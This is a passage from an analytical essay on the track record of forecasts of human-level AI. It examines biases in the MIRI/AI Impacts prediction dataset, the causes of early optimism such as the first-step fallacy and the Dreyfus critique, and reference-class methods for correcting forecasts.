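Correcting the labels doesn't fix all of the database's problems. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts revised it entry by entry. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, summaries of surveys, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. This left about 65 of the original 95 entries. The median of Armstrong's estimates stayed at 2030, so the removed entries had not distorted it, but they had made the body of evidence look about 50% larger than it was.

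The 65 forecasts are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser, who had helped commission the original database, sorted them by source. Five come from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews the blogger Alexander Kruel did in 2011 and 2012. These make up 46 of the 65, or about 70 percent. Muehlhauser puts the number of remaining forecasts at 29, but that would bring the total to 75, so he presumably meant 19.

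The searchers had ties to some of the forecasters. Their employer had created the website LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the group of futurists. Muehlhauser thinks searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. This is one reason he advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

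A more general problem is that most entries are public statements rather than survey answers. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several ways this favors early dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it.

Some people also express a view about timing that never gets counted as a forecast. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a researcher searching for forecasts will find them. The others will describe a world without it, often without mentioning AI. Even an explicit view can be left out. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the database included only Kurzweil's side of the bet as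 a prediction.

In another case, the wording of a question seems to have produced the forecasts. The database contained several estimates of seventy years from a group whose members had apparently been choosing between "within seventy years", "much later" and "never". Only the first answer counted as a prediction. If the question had offered fifty years instead, the estimates would have been fifty years. AI Impacts tried to remove such entries.

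Optimism may also determine who becomes an expert. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think AI will advance quickly are more likely to go into AI, and that those who expect general intelligence soon are more likely to work on it directly. The statements from 2000 onwards include 13 by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers, but only 12 by everyone else. If the argument is right, the predictions in the sample skew early by something like decades. Such selection could explain why AGI researchers' predictions are about two decades earlier than other AI researchers', but the same gap would appear if AGI researchers knew more about the subject.

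Surveys help to estimate how much the choice to publish matters, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions and often answer anonymously. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people:

| Survey | Median in similar public statements | Median in survey |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 |
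| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 |
| FHI | 2033–2062 | 2050 |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 |

Three surveys gave clearly later dates than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a date two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range that the statements covered. AI Impacts put the typical gap at about a decade in this comparison and at less than a decade in its discussion of publication biases. The estimate is loose because Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and statements, so two of the seven comparisons partly compare the same answers with each other. The online discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* describes the assessment as "very cursory".

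The true gap could also be larger, because people's public statements may give later dates than they actually expect. Someone who expects AI in 2040 may say in public that it will exist by 2060, if 2060 is the year under discussion. AI Impacts would then record 2060, whereas survey respondents usually give their median directly.

If published forecasts run about ten years early, most researchers could have expected a longer wait than the database's peak of fifteen to twenty-five years. Selective publication could also keep the peak in place from one decade to the next without anyone postponing a prediction. In each decade, the people who expected AI soonest would publish, and they would predict waits about as long as earlier forecasters had. Kurzweil has kept to 2029, so his predicted wait gets a year shorter every year. Good postponed his date between 1962 and 1970, and the saying that AI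 is always twenty years away suggests that forecasters keep doing this. The database can't show how common it is, because the predictions come mostly from different people.

### Failed forecasts and the rest

Armstrong and Sotala's most worrying result was that the horizons of 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed were distributed strikingly like those of all the others. They inferred that recent forecasters probably have the same biases as the ones who were wrong.

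AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a flaw in this inference. A ten-year forecast made in 1995 could fail by 2012, but a thirty-year forecast made the same year could not, however bad its reasoning. The failed group therefore contains too many short forecasts.

AI Impacts illustrates the problem with an imaginary case, and a version with round numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people predict when human-level AI will arrive. Each time, ten say it is ten years away, ten say twenty and ten say thirty. At the end of 2010, it still has not arrived.

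| Year of forecast | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 failed |
| 1990 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 still open |
| 2000 | 10 failed | 10 still open | 10 still open |

Sixty forecasts have failed. Half of them were for ten years ahead, a third for twenty and a sixth for thirty. This mix differs from that of the full set, since forecasters split evenly among these three horizons every time.

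Suppose people make a new round of forecasts in 2010, after which the full set has the same proportions as the failed forecasts. This could happen if sixty of the new forecasters said ten years, thirty said twenty and none said thirty. They would have to behave quite differently from everyone before them. So if failed forecasts look like all forecasts, that is evidence that recent forecasters differ from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

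The bias would be small if the forecasts were made over a period much longer than the time they looked ahead. In the real database both are about twenty years, so AI Impacts thinks the bias matters. It matters less for the oldest forecasts. Most of the 15 failed forecasts date from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and a twenty-year forecast from 1965 had plenty of time to fail by 2012. But Armstrong and Sotala compared them with the full set, which consists mostly of forecasts that had not yet had enough time to fail.

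Armstrong noticed that the failed group contained no very long forecasts. His first report explained that nobody in the database had looked more than fifty years ahead before the 1990s. But this absence is partly a result of how he handled the data. In the early decades, many doubters said that AI was impossible, and he left them off the graph because they gave no date. Armstrong suggested that people like them now say "in a century or two" instead. He also used only the median answer from each survey. One reader objected that this discards the longest forecasts, as it did with the 1972 poll of computer scientists.

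The most recent forecasts in the database are also still untested, so they shouldn't be presumed wrong. Someone who predicted in 2012 that human-level AI was fifteen to twenty-five years away named a date between 2027 and 2037, and none of those dates has passed.

### Whether the horizon stayed the same

A fairer test sorts all forecasts, failed or not, by when people made them. AI Impacts did this with its edited version of the database. It used the year from which each forecaster implied that human-level AI would be more likely than not, rather than Armstrong's medians. The median horizon on this measure was thirty years.

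The correlation between the date of a forecast and its horizon was 0.13, so the date accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in horizons. The correlation would have been about zero if the two were unrelated, and −1 if all the forecasters had agreed on one fixed year, say 2030, because every horizon would then have been a year shorter for each year that passed. Taken alone, the weak correlation favors the view that forecasters look roughly the same distance ahead whenever they are asked.

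But most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another. Even if forecasters had never moved their predicted dates, their horizons would have shortened by only about twenty years over that period. That change would be hard to see among forecasts that differ by fifty years or more, some of which are for dates more than a century ahead. A low correlation is therefore roughly what we should expect whether or not the horizon was constant.

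AI Impacts also compared forecasts from before 2000 with later ones. For any given number of years ahead, the share of forecasters who expected AI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily happen by chance. This is only weak evidence that forecasts stayed stable over half a century, because AI Impacts classified just 18 forecasters in the earlier group and 41 in the later one. With groups that small, the gap would have to reach nearly 40 points to be significant on a standard statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test), so large changes in forecasting habits could have gone undetected. The earlier group also comes largely from the 1990s, just before the later one begins, because the search found hardly any forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s.

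The database contains only six forecasts from before 1980, and all six had horizons below the thirty-year median. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, each forecast would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 1.6 percent. The earliest public forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, though the larger poll of 1972 suggests that their colleagues were not.

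This result only partly counts against the claim that forecasts cluster in the same way regardless of when people make them. A horizon below thirty years is compatible with a peak at fifteen to twenty-five, and several early forecasts by Simon, Good and Minsky were in or near that range. Later forecasters still often gave horizons in that range, but many others now gave much longer ones.

Armstrong thought the overall similarity counted against modern forecasters, because well-informed and unbiased experts would be extraordinarily unlikely to arrive at the same spread of horizons as their mistaken predecessors. AI Impacts agrees that unchanged forecasts are some evidence that people are ignoring new information, but considers this evidence weaker than it looks, because a sensible person can sometimes give the same horizon year after year. For example, someone who thinks there is a steady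 3.4 percent chance of human-level AI each year will keep putting the median about twenty years ahead until it arrives.

The cluster is a moderately strong pattern in public statements between about 1990 and 2012. It is clearest among AGI researchers and futurists, and barely visible among other AI researchers. The database has too few forecasts from before 1990 to show whether the peak was in the same place then, and it covers almost nothing after 2012. Later surveys of AI researchers don't show a constant horizon either.

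## Why early forecasters expected human-level AI too soon

The old errors matter for today's forecasts only if their causes persist. Some of the causes that writers have proposed would make forecasts too early. Others would make them inaccurate in either direction, which is a reason to forecast a wider range of dates but not a later one.

### Mistaking a first step for progress

A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes criticized the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program succeed and assume that a practical, intelligent machine will follow. People usually solve the easiest parts of a problem first, so anyone who extrapolates from the early pace will underestimate how long the rest will take.

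By 1954, machine translation researchers had a mechanical dictionary that replaced words one at a time. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who studied the field, recalled that early progress convinced many researchers that a working system was "just around the corner". He wrote that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few that remained were very hard. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) collects this and similar cases. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved simple theorems in geometry, claimed in 1960 that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

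Chess encouraged the same mistake on a larger scale. According to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, many early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. If they were right, progress at chess would also be progress toward general intelligence. But many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at other things, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Early successes were misleading even about chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board, but four years later the program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

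Researchers also misjudged which tasks would be hard for computers. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that computers of the 1950s could already do calculations that otherwise required a highly skilled person. Understanding English turned out to be harder for computers, although it was natural to assume it would be easier because any child can do it. This pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox, in which formal reasoning takes a computer little computation while seeing and moving take an enormous amount.

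There is good evidence that forecasters extrapolated from early programs, because they described their own reasoning. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get from existing programs to the feats they had predicted. People could make the same mistake today when they infer general ability from success on a test, and critics of deep learning say they do.

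### Forecasting without feedback

The psychologist James Shanteau found that how well experts judge depends mainly on the task. Armstrong and Sotala used his list of conditions that affect expert judgment to assess AI forecasting.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | What they are judging changes |
| They are judging things | They are judging behavior |
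| They agree about what they are judging | They disagree about what they are judging |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task is repetitive | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it into parts |
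| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The only condition that Armstrong and Sotala thought clearly favored AI forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors. They considered the lack of feedback especially damaging. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but Good could not find out until 1978 that his 1962 forecast was wrong, and by then he had made two more.

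AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) is more cautious. Experts predict some things well, and have successfully predicted the existence of the Higgs boson and the outcomes of chemical reactions. AI forecasting does seem to be among the tasks they do badly, but AI Impacts had not investigated how badly they do them.

A lack of feedback alone would make some forecasts too early and others too late, so something else must have biased them toward early dates. The lack of feedback then made this bias harder to notice. Researchers did eventually notice it, since they grew more cautious in the 1970s after their early hopes had failed.

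Forecasters still can't check their predicted dates for human-level AI, but they can break the problem into parts and test their predictions of nearer events, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend.

### Steady work and unknown insights

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is hard work and money that people can rely on to produce a result. Their best example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which averages out the efforts of many engineers. Insight is a new and unexpected idea, which is much harder to schedule. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove it. They at least know what they have to prove, whereas AI researchers may not know what insights they lack.

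Many forecasters in the database treated AI as a problem that steady work would solve. They estimated when computers would match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, and gave that as the date for human-level AI. As Armstrong and Sotala point out, this works only if no new insights are needed, and forecasters often didn't argue for that. Turing's forecast failed in this way, because computers had the storage he expected on time but researchers still lacked the ideas for using it.

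A forecaster who overlooks some of the insights needed for human-level AI will predict it too early and give too narrow a range of dates. Suppose human-level AI requires three insights, one after another, and each takes a random time that averages fifteen years. The median wait is then forty years, with a one in ten chance of more than eighty. A forecaster who knows about only one of the three will give a median of ten years and a one in ten chance of more than thirty-five. The wait would be shorter if any one of several insights could lead to human-level AI on its own, but Armstrong and Sotala say that a forecaster would need good grounds to assume this.

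This cause can still make forecasts too early today. Anyone who predicts a date by extrapolating computing power assumes that researchers already have the ideas they need or will have them by then. Whether that assumption is correct is one of the main disagreements about deep learning.

### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 1994 paper on it by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, and say that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it.

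The attempt to build a print-reading machine looks like a case of this. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler, who worked on machine translation, said that "we" would have a device within about two years that could read a whole page at a glance. Bar-Hillel liked to collect failed promises of this kind, but in 1959 he too passed on a date that was too early, reporting that the best estimates he knew of were now five years. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, expected such devices to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewritten pages, for the foreseeable future.

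But the planning fallacy probably can't explain errors of several decades by itself. Armstrong and Sotala mention that release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous, even though making a game takes much creative work. Game developers already know how to make a game, whereas Simon and Good were forecasting something that nobody knew how to make, and other people would have to do most of the work.

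In the database, people trying to build general intelligence gave dates for human-level AI that were about two decades earlier than their colleagues' dates. The planning fallacy could explain this gap, but it could also arise because optimists are more likely to work on AGI. Today the fallacy is most likely to affect AI companies' forecasts about their own systems.

### Dates that suit the forecaster

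Forecasters may also benefit from predicting a date fifteen to twenty-five years away. That is close enough for people to care, so the forecaster gets credit for working on something important, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. A reader who commented on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* suggested that people will forget the prediction even before the forecaster retires.

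Some researchers felt pressure to exaggerate. Patrick Winston told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." But he was describing how researchers won funding, not how they chose dates for human-level AI. Simon's boldest predictions don't fit this explanation, because he gave them ten years to come true and was still working when they failed.

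The cluster of dates is also poor evidence that forecasters were trying to win credit, since they might choose the same range honestly. AI Impacts found weak evidence that people favor dates about twenty years away, and little evidence that a bias is responsible. If forecasters wanted credit, they should give later dates in anonymous surveys. Survey dates do tend to be somewhat later, but selective publication could explain that.

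AI Impacts thinks the only plausible large biases in forecasts of human-level AI come from who makes them and, to a lesser extent, which ones get published. If so, some of the apparent optimism of past forecasts reflects who made them rather than mistakes in reasoning.

Companies that raise money on the promise of human-level AI still have a reason to give early dates. But someone who says it is three years away may not have retired by then, and could have to answer for a wrong forecast.

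### The Maes-Garreau law

Another theory is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each date fell around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this story to Kelly, who heard it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and says that nobody kept the data.

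Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 (22 percent) predicted that human-level AI would arrive within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. Even that may be coincidence, because 20 percent would fall in that ten-year window if the gaps between predicted AI and expected death were spread evenly over fifty years.

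AI Impacts used another test of whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If they do, older people should expect AI much sooner than younger people do. In the database, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

These results are evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but people could still think wishfully about AI without expecting it to save their lives. The law might also hold for other technologies. AI Impacts suggests it is more plausible for mind uploading, which could directly save someone from death, than for human-level AI.

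### Whether anyone could have known in 1965

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation asked Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. According to Brey (2001), he got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. His report compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and, encouraged by this early success, spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

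Dreyfus first reviewed the field's record and found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had early success and then ran into unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition had been hard from the start, and he thought progress in the other areas depended on it.

Dreyfus then argued that these difficulties all arose because programs of the time had to search through explicit alternatives, which soon became too numerous to manage. A human chess player can notice that an enemy rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn. Something about the whole board draws attention to the rook, and the player works through possible moves only afterward. Dreyfus thought people relied on similar abilities to pick out what is essential in a problem and to understand ambiguous sentences.

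Early researchers assumed that human thought consists of explicit steps like those in their programs, performed unconsciously, and that harder tasks only needed more of them. Dreyfus replied that success at logic puzzles or word-by-word translation was no evidence that programs could handle everyday language, which was a different kind of task. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims to have made progress towards the moon.

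Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and that good chess programs and machine translation were much further off than their promoters thought. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and add that he was often right for the right reasons, for example about ambiguity.

But Dreyfus also claimed that digital computers were probably near their limit. He recommended that people cooperate with computers in the short run and look to non-digital machines in the long run. He admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, but thought this impossible in practice. Even if he was right about that, programmers might still find another way to get similar results. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks, which run on digital computers, already outperformed humans in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem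 solving.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that Dreyfus took the failure of particular programs as proof that no program could succeed, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert also denied that the field was stagnating, and reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus himself while the report was in press. These are good objections to the claim that a limit was near, but they don't show that the early forecasts were sound. Simon had predicted that a program would be world chess champion by 1967, and beating one amateur fell far short of that.

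Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus's critique was largely correct, "in a way that seems quite impressive in hindsight". He reads its claims about "digital computers" as claims about computers programmed with the methods of the time. This reading makes the report look better, but it is hard to reconcile with the report's advice to look to non-digital machines. He guesses that the report would have persuaded him in 1965, but he isn't confident, because he might have deferred to the experts or never read a philosopher's attack on them.

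Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 had good reasons to doubt Dreyfus, because he was an outsider contradicting people who had built computers and programming languages. Still, they say, researchers should have admitted that he might be right and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

They didn't need to accept Dreyfus's philosophy to do that, because much of his evidence came from the researchers' own papers. Newell had written in 1962 that most of the problems he had met in organizing his programs were still at least partly unsolved. Gelernter's and Reifler's deadlines had both passed. This was enough reason for someone in 1965 to distrust a forecast of human-level AI in twenty years, but it didn't support a different date, and Dreyfus didn't offer one.

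## How to correct a forecast for past errors

Budgets for roads and railways often prove too low, and planners have a standard way to correct them, called reference-class forecasting. They look at similar past projects, measure how far the original estimates missed, and adjust the new estimate accordingly. This works because the past projects are finished, so planners know how large the errors were. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody knows the full size of any error in predicting it.

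### Correcting with finished projects

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a textbook that he and a team began writing for Israeli schools in the 1970s. After a year's work, everyone on the team guessed that a draft would take another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculums, how long similar teams had needed from that stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

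Fox himself had just guessed about two years, like everyone else. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame such optimism on an "inside view", in which people forecast from their plans and scenarios. Someone who takes the outside view ignores the plan and looks at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman admits the close match in his case was "surely a fluke". He claims only that the outside view indicates the approximate answer.

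The teams that gave up are easy to mishandle. If Fox had left them out, his estimate of the typical wait would have been about eight and a half years, the middle of his range. If he had counted them as teams that never finish, the median wait across all teams would have been about nine and a half years, with a 40 percent chance that the book would never be finished.

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how he turned the outside view into a procedure for the British Department for Transport. For roads, he collected 172 completed projects and worked out how often costs had overrun by each percentage. A planner then raises a new budget by an amount that depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. For a project that its planners expect to cost £100 million, the corrected budgets are:

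| Accepted chance of an overrun | Road | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £115 million | £140 million |
| 20% | £132 million | £157 million |
| 10% | £145 million | £168 million |

Past errors shift the forecast's median and widen its range. The top row of the table shows how far to shift the median, and the gaps between rows show how much to widen the range to allow for worse cases. The correction also depends on the reference class, and is much larger for rail than for road.

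Flyvbjerg warns that it is harder to find the right reference class for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), who set out the original method in *Intuitive Prediction*, considered some forecasting problems "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar cases to draw on. One of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. The date of human-level AI looks like the same kind of problem.

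They also suggested a solution. Two development projects that are too different to compare by cost may still be comparable by percentage overrun, because that depends on how realistic planners are in general. For AI, the equivalent would be the time human-level AI took to arrive divided by the time predicted.

### When every error is still growing

In 1962, Good forecast a date of 1978, sixteen years ahead. By the end of 2026, 64 years will have passed, so the wait will be more than four times as long as he predicted, and his forecast will be off by more than 48 years. Statisticians call such an error "censored" because they know only that it exceeds some amount.

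The table applies three such errors to a forecast with a median at the end of 2030, Kokotajlo's median year. That is four years from the end of 2026.

| Past forecast | Predicted wait | Wait so far | 2030 corrected by ratio | 2030 corrected by lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 20 years | 66 years (3.3 times) | After early 2040 | After 2076 |
| Good, 1962 | 16 years | 64 years (4.0 times) | After 2042 | After 2078 |
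| Good, 1970 | 24 years | 56 years (2.3 times) | After early 2036 | After 2062 |

The ratio correction multiplies the four years by the number in brackets. The lateness correction adds the number of years that have passed since the old forecast's predicted date, such as 48 for Good's 1962 forecast. Correcting for the error in Good's forecast moves 2030 to after 2042 with the ratio correction, or to after 2078 with the lateness correction. Both dates are lower limits, so "after 2042" could mean 2043 or 2300.

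The ratio suits cases where forecasters overlook a certain share of the work, because their errors should then grow with the length of the predicted wait. If everyone is waiting for the same missing idea, lateness is more suitable, because the delay may have little to do with the predicted date.

Both corrections also give strange results. Multiplying the predicted wait from 2026 by four turns a forecast of 2027 into 2030, but a forecast of 2060 into 2162, so the most cautious forecasters get the largest correction. Adding 48 years turns 2027 into 2075, even if the forecaster has seen a nearly finished machine.

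An analyst could compare large and small finished road projects to see whether they overran by similar percentages or by similar sums. The AI forecasts can't settle the same question, because a single arrival date will determine all of their errors. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2030, Good's two forecasts will have been 52 and 36 years too early. If it arrives at the end of 2100, they will have been 122 and 106 years too early. The errors differ by sixteen years in both cases only because he named dates sixteen years apart, so we can't use that difference to predict how far off the next forecaster will be. If human-level AI does arrive in 2030, for example, Good will have been wrong by decades and Kokotajlo will have been right.

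Fitting a distribution to the errors doesn't help either. Suppose the ratio of actual to predicted waits follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m*. The chance of a ratio above 4 is e^(−4/*m*), which is 37 percent if *m* is 4, 90 percent if *m* is 40 and 99 percent if *m* is 400. The fit to what we have seen keeps improving as *m* grows, so the censored errors, taken alone, fit best with human-level AI never arriving. An analyst who wants a finite answer has to assume how large errors can get, and that assumption largely determines the answer.

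Like any list of failed predictions, the table leaves out forecasts whose dates haven't arrived. If someone told Michie in 1972 that human-level AI was a century away, the error in that forecast is censored too, and its ratio is so far known only to exceed 0.54. A fair collection would include such forecasts, though they don't set an upper limit either.

### Many forecasts of one event

The fifteen failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's database sound like strong evidence of optimism, but they were all about the same event.

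Suppose fifteen people each give a different road an even chance of opening on time. If they have the odds right and the roads don't affect one another, the chance that all fifteen open late is 1 in 32,768. Fifteen late roads would be overwhelming evidence that these people are too optimistic. Now suppose all fifteen give the same road an even chance. If they have the odds right, there is a one in two chance that it opens late and they are all wrong together.

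The AI forecasts are closer to the case of the single road, but differ from it because the forecasters named different years. Human-level AI could have arrived between 1978 and 1994, and its absence in those years is additional evidence. But if someone else had also named 1978, their failure would have added almost no evidence to Good's. It therefore makes more sense to count the years without human-level AI than the failed forecasts.

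Under a standard formula, *n* errors that all have correlation *r* with one another are as informative about the average error as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen errors are about as informative as two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9, about as informative as one. The errors in AI forecasts are probably highly correlated, because the unknown arrival date could vary by a century or more, and any change in it would change every error by the same amount.

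The forecasters also influenced one another. Simon and Newell worked together, and in 1961 Minsky thought that Simon and his colleagues shared his view. People who share a mistaken assumption tend to be wrong together, even when they forecast separate events.

Forecasts of narrower achievements are better evidence, because each has its own outcome and some have already resolved. The error in Simon's chess forecast, for example, is fully known. He predicted ten years and it took forty, which is four times as long and thirty years late. For a forecast made in 2026 that predicts 2030, multiplying the wait by four gives 2042, and adding thirty years gives 2060. But someone would have to collect many such cases, including achievements that came earlier than predicted, before using them to correct a forecast.

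### Early forecasts and uninformative ones

If forecasters consistently predict human-level AI too early, we should move their dates later, but if their dates carry no information, we should ignore them. People who cite past forecasts that failed often don't say which problem they have in mind.

Flyvbjerg told bias from noise by averaging the errors in planners' cost forecasts. If the planners had merely used poor data, some projects would have cost more than expected and others less, and the errors would have averaged close to zero. Instead, costs overran by 20 percent on average for roads and 45 percent for rail, so the planners were biased. We can't apply this test to forecasts of human-level AI, because we won't know which ones were too late until it arrives.

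For noisy forecasts, Kahneman and Tversky give a different correction. They imagine a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The best forecast would be 4,000 if the publisher's guesses had no connection with sales, and 12,000 if they were perfect. If the correlation between guesses and sales is 0.6, the forecast should be 60 percent of the way from the average to the guess, or 8,800.

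The same correction would work for AI if we knew the average wait for inventions of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the average wait is forty years, counted from the end of 2026. The table shows how the correction would change a forecast of four years and one of sixty.

| Correlation between forecasts and outcomes | Forecast of 4 years becomes | Forecast of 60 years becomes |
|---|---|---|
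| 1.0 | 4 years | 60 years |
| 0.6 | 18 years | 52 years |
| 0 | 40 years | 40 years |

The correction shortens the longer forecast, so distrusting forecasters is different from adding twenty years to whatever they say. If people choose a date because it sounds neither too soon nor too far off, as Muehlhauser suspects, adding twenty years makes it no more informative. A forecaster who believes this should start instead from a base rate, such as one based on how many years researchers have tried without success.

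A noisy forecast also needs a wider range of dates. Under standard assumptions, Kahneman and Tversky say, the range for one case should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where *r* is again the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 therefore narrows the range by only 8 percent. People usually choose ranges that are far too narrow. In the studies they cite, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, but typically more than a quarter of the answers fell outside. Urging people to widen their ranges did little to fix this.

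Good's forecast of 1994, plus or minus ten years, looks like a case of this overconfidence, but one missed range can't show whether he was biased, unlucky or guessing. Evidence of bias in the early forecasts has to come from how people reasoned, not from the size of their errors. One example is their habit of extrapolating from a program's first success.

### The record of other long-range forecasts

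Long-range forecasts about other subjects can provide cases whose outcomes are already known. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could pass IQ tests but do nothing else would count, or one that could beat people at chess. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. If half of someone's forecasts came true, we would need to know whether they had been 50 or 90 percent sure of each to judge whether they were overconfident. And unless we compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending a trend, we can't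 tell whether the forecaster was skilled or the questions were easy.

Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent forecasting exercises ever checked whether the forecasts were right. He commissioned a new study from researchers who had done one of the more transparent reviews, but its results were also hard to learn from.

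The scores that do exist vary widely. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarize several in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. In a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, about 38 percent of technology forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones did. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of its horizon. Good's 1962 forecast would have passed if the machine had arrived between about 1973 and 1983. These rates don't show whether the failed forecasts were too early or too late, so they are a reason to widen the range of dates in a long-range forecast but not to shift it. In another study, of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80 percent were correct for computers and communications but less than 50 percent for other fields.

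Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Overall, the forecasts were quite accurate. But a technology counted as a success if it existed by 2020, even if it had arrived many years earlier, so the scoring could identify forecasters who expected things too soon but not those who expected them too late. Kott and Perconti also dropped qualifiers such as "it is possible" from the forecasts, so it is unclear how confident the original writers were.

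A newer study avoids several of these problems, though it is about politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that gave probabilities of particular countries becoming declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also gave probabilities of border changes over the same periods.

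Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and others 0.057. On borders, experts did no better than others, averaging 0.097 to the others' 0.092. Errors grew on both subjects as forecasts reached further ahead, but two and a half times as fast for borders.

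The forecasters expected too much nuclear proliferation but, on average, too little change in borders. This counts against a general rule that people expect change too soon. The evidence is thin, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the questions were about things that change slowly. Still, some of them knew something useful about events up to 25 years away, so not every long-range forecast is noise.

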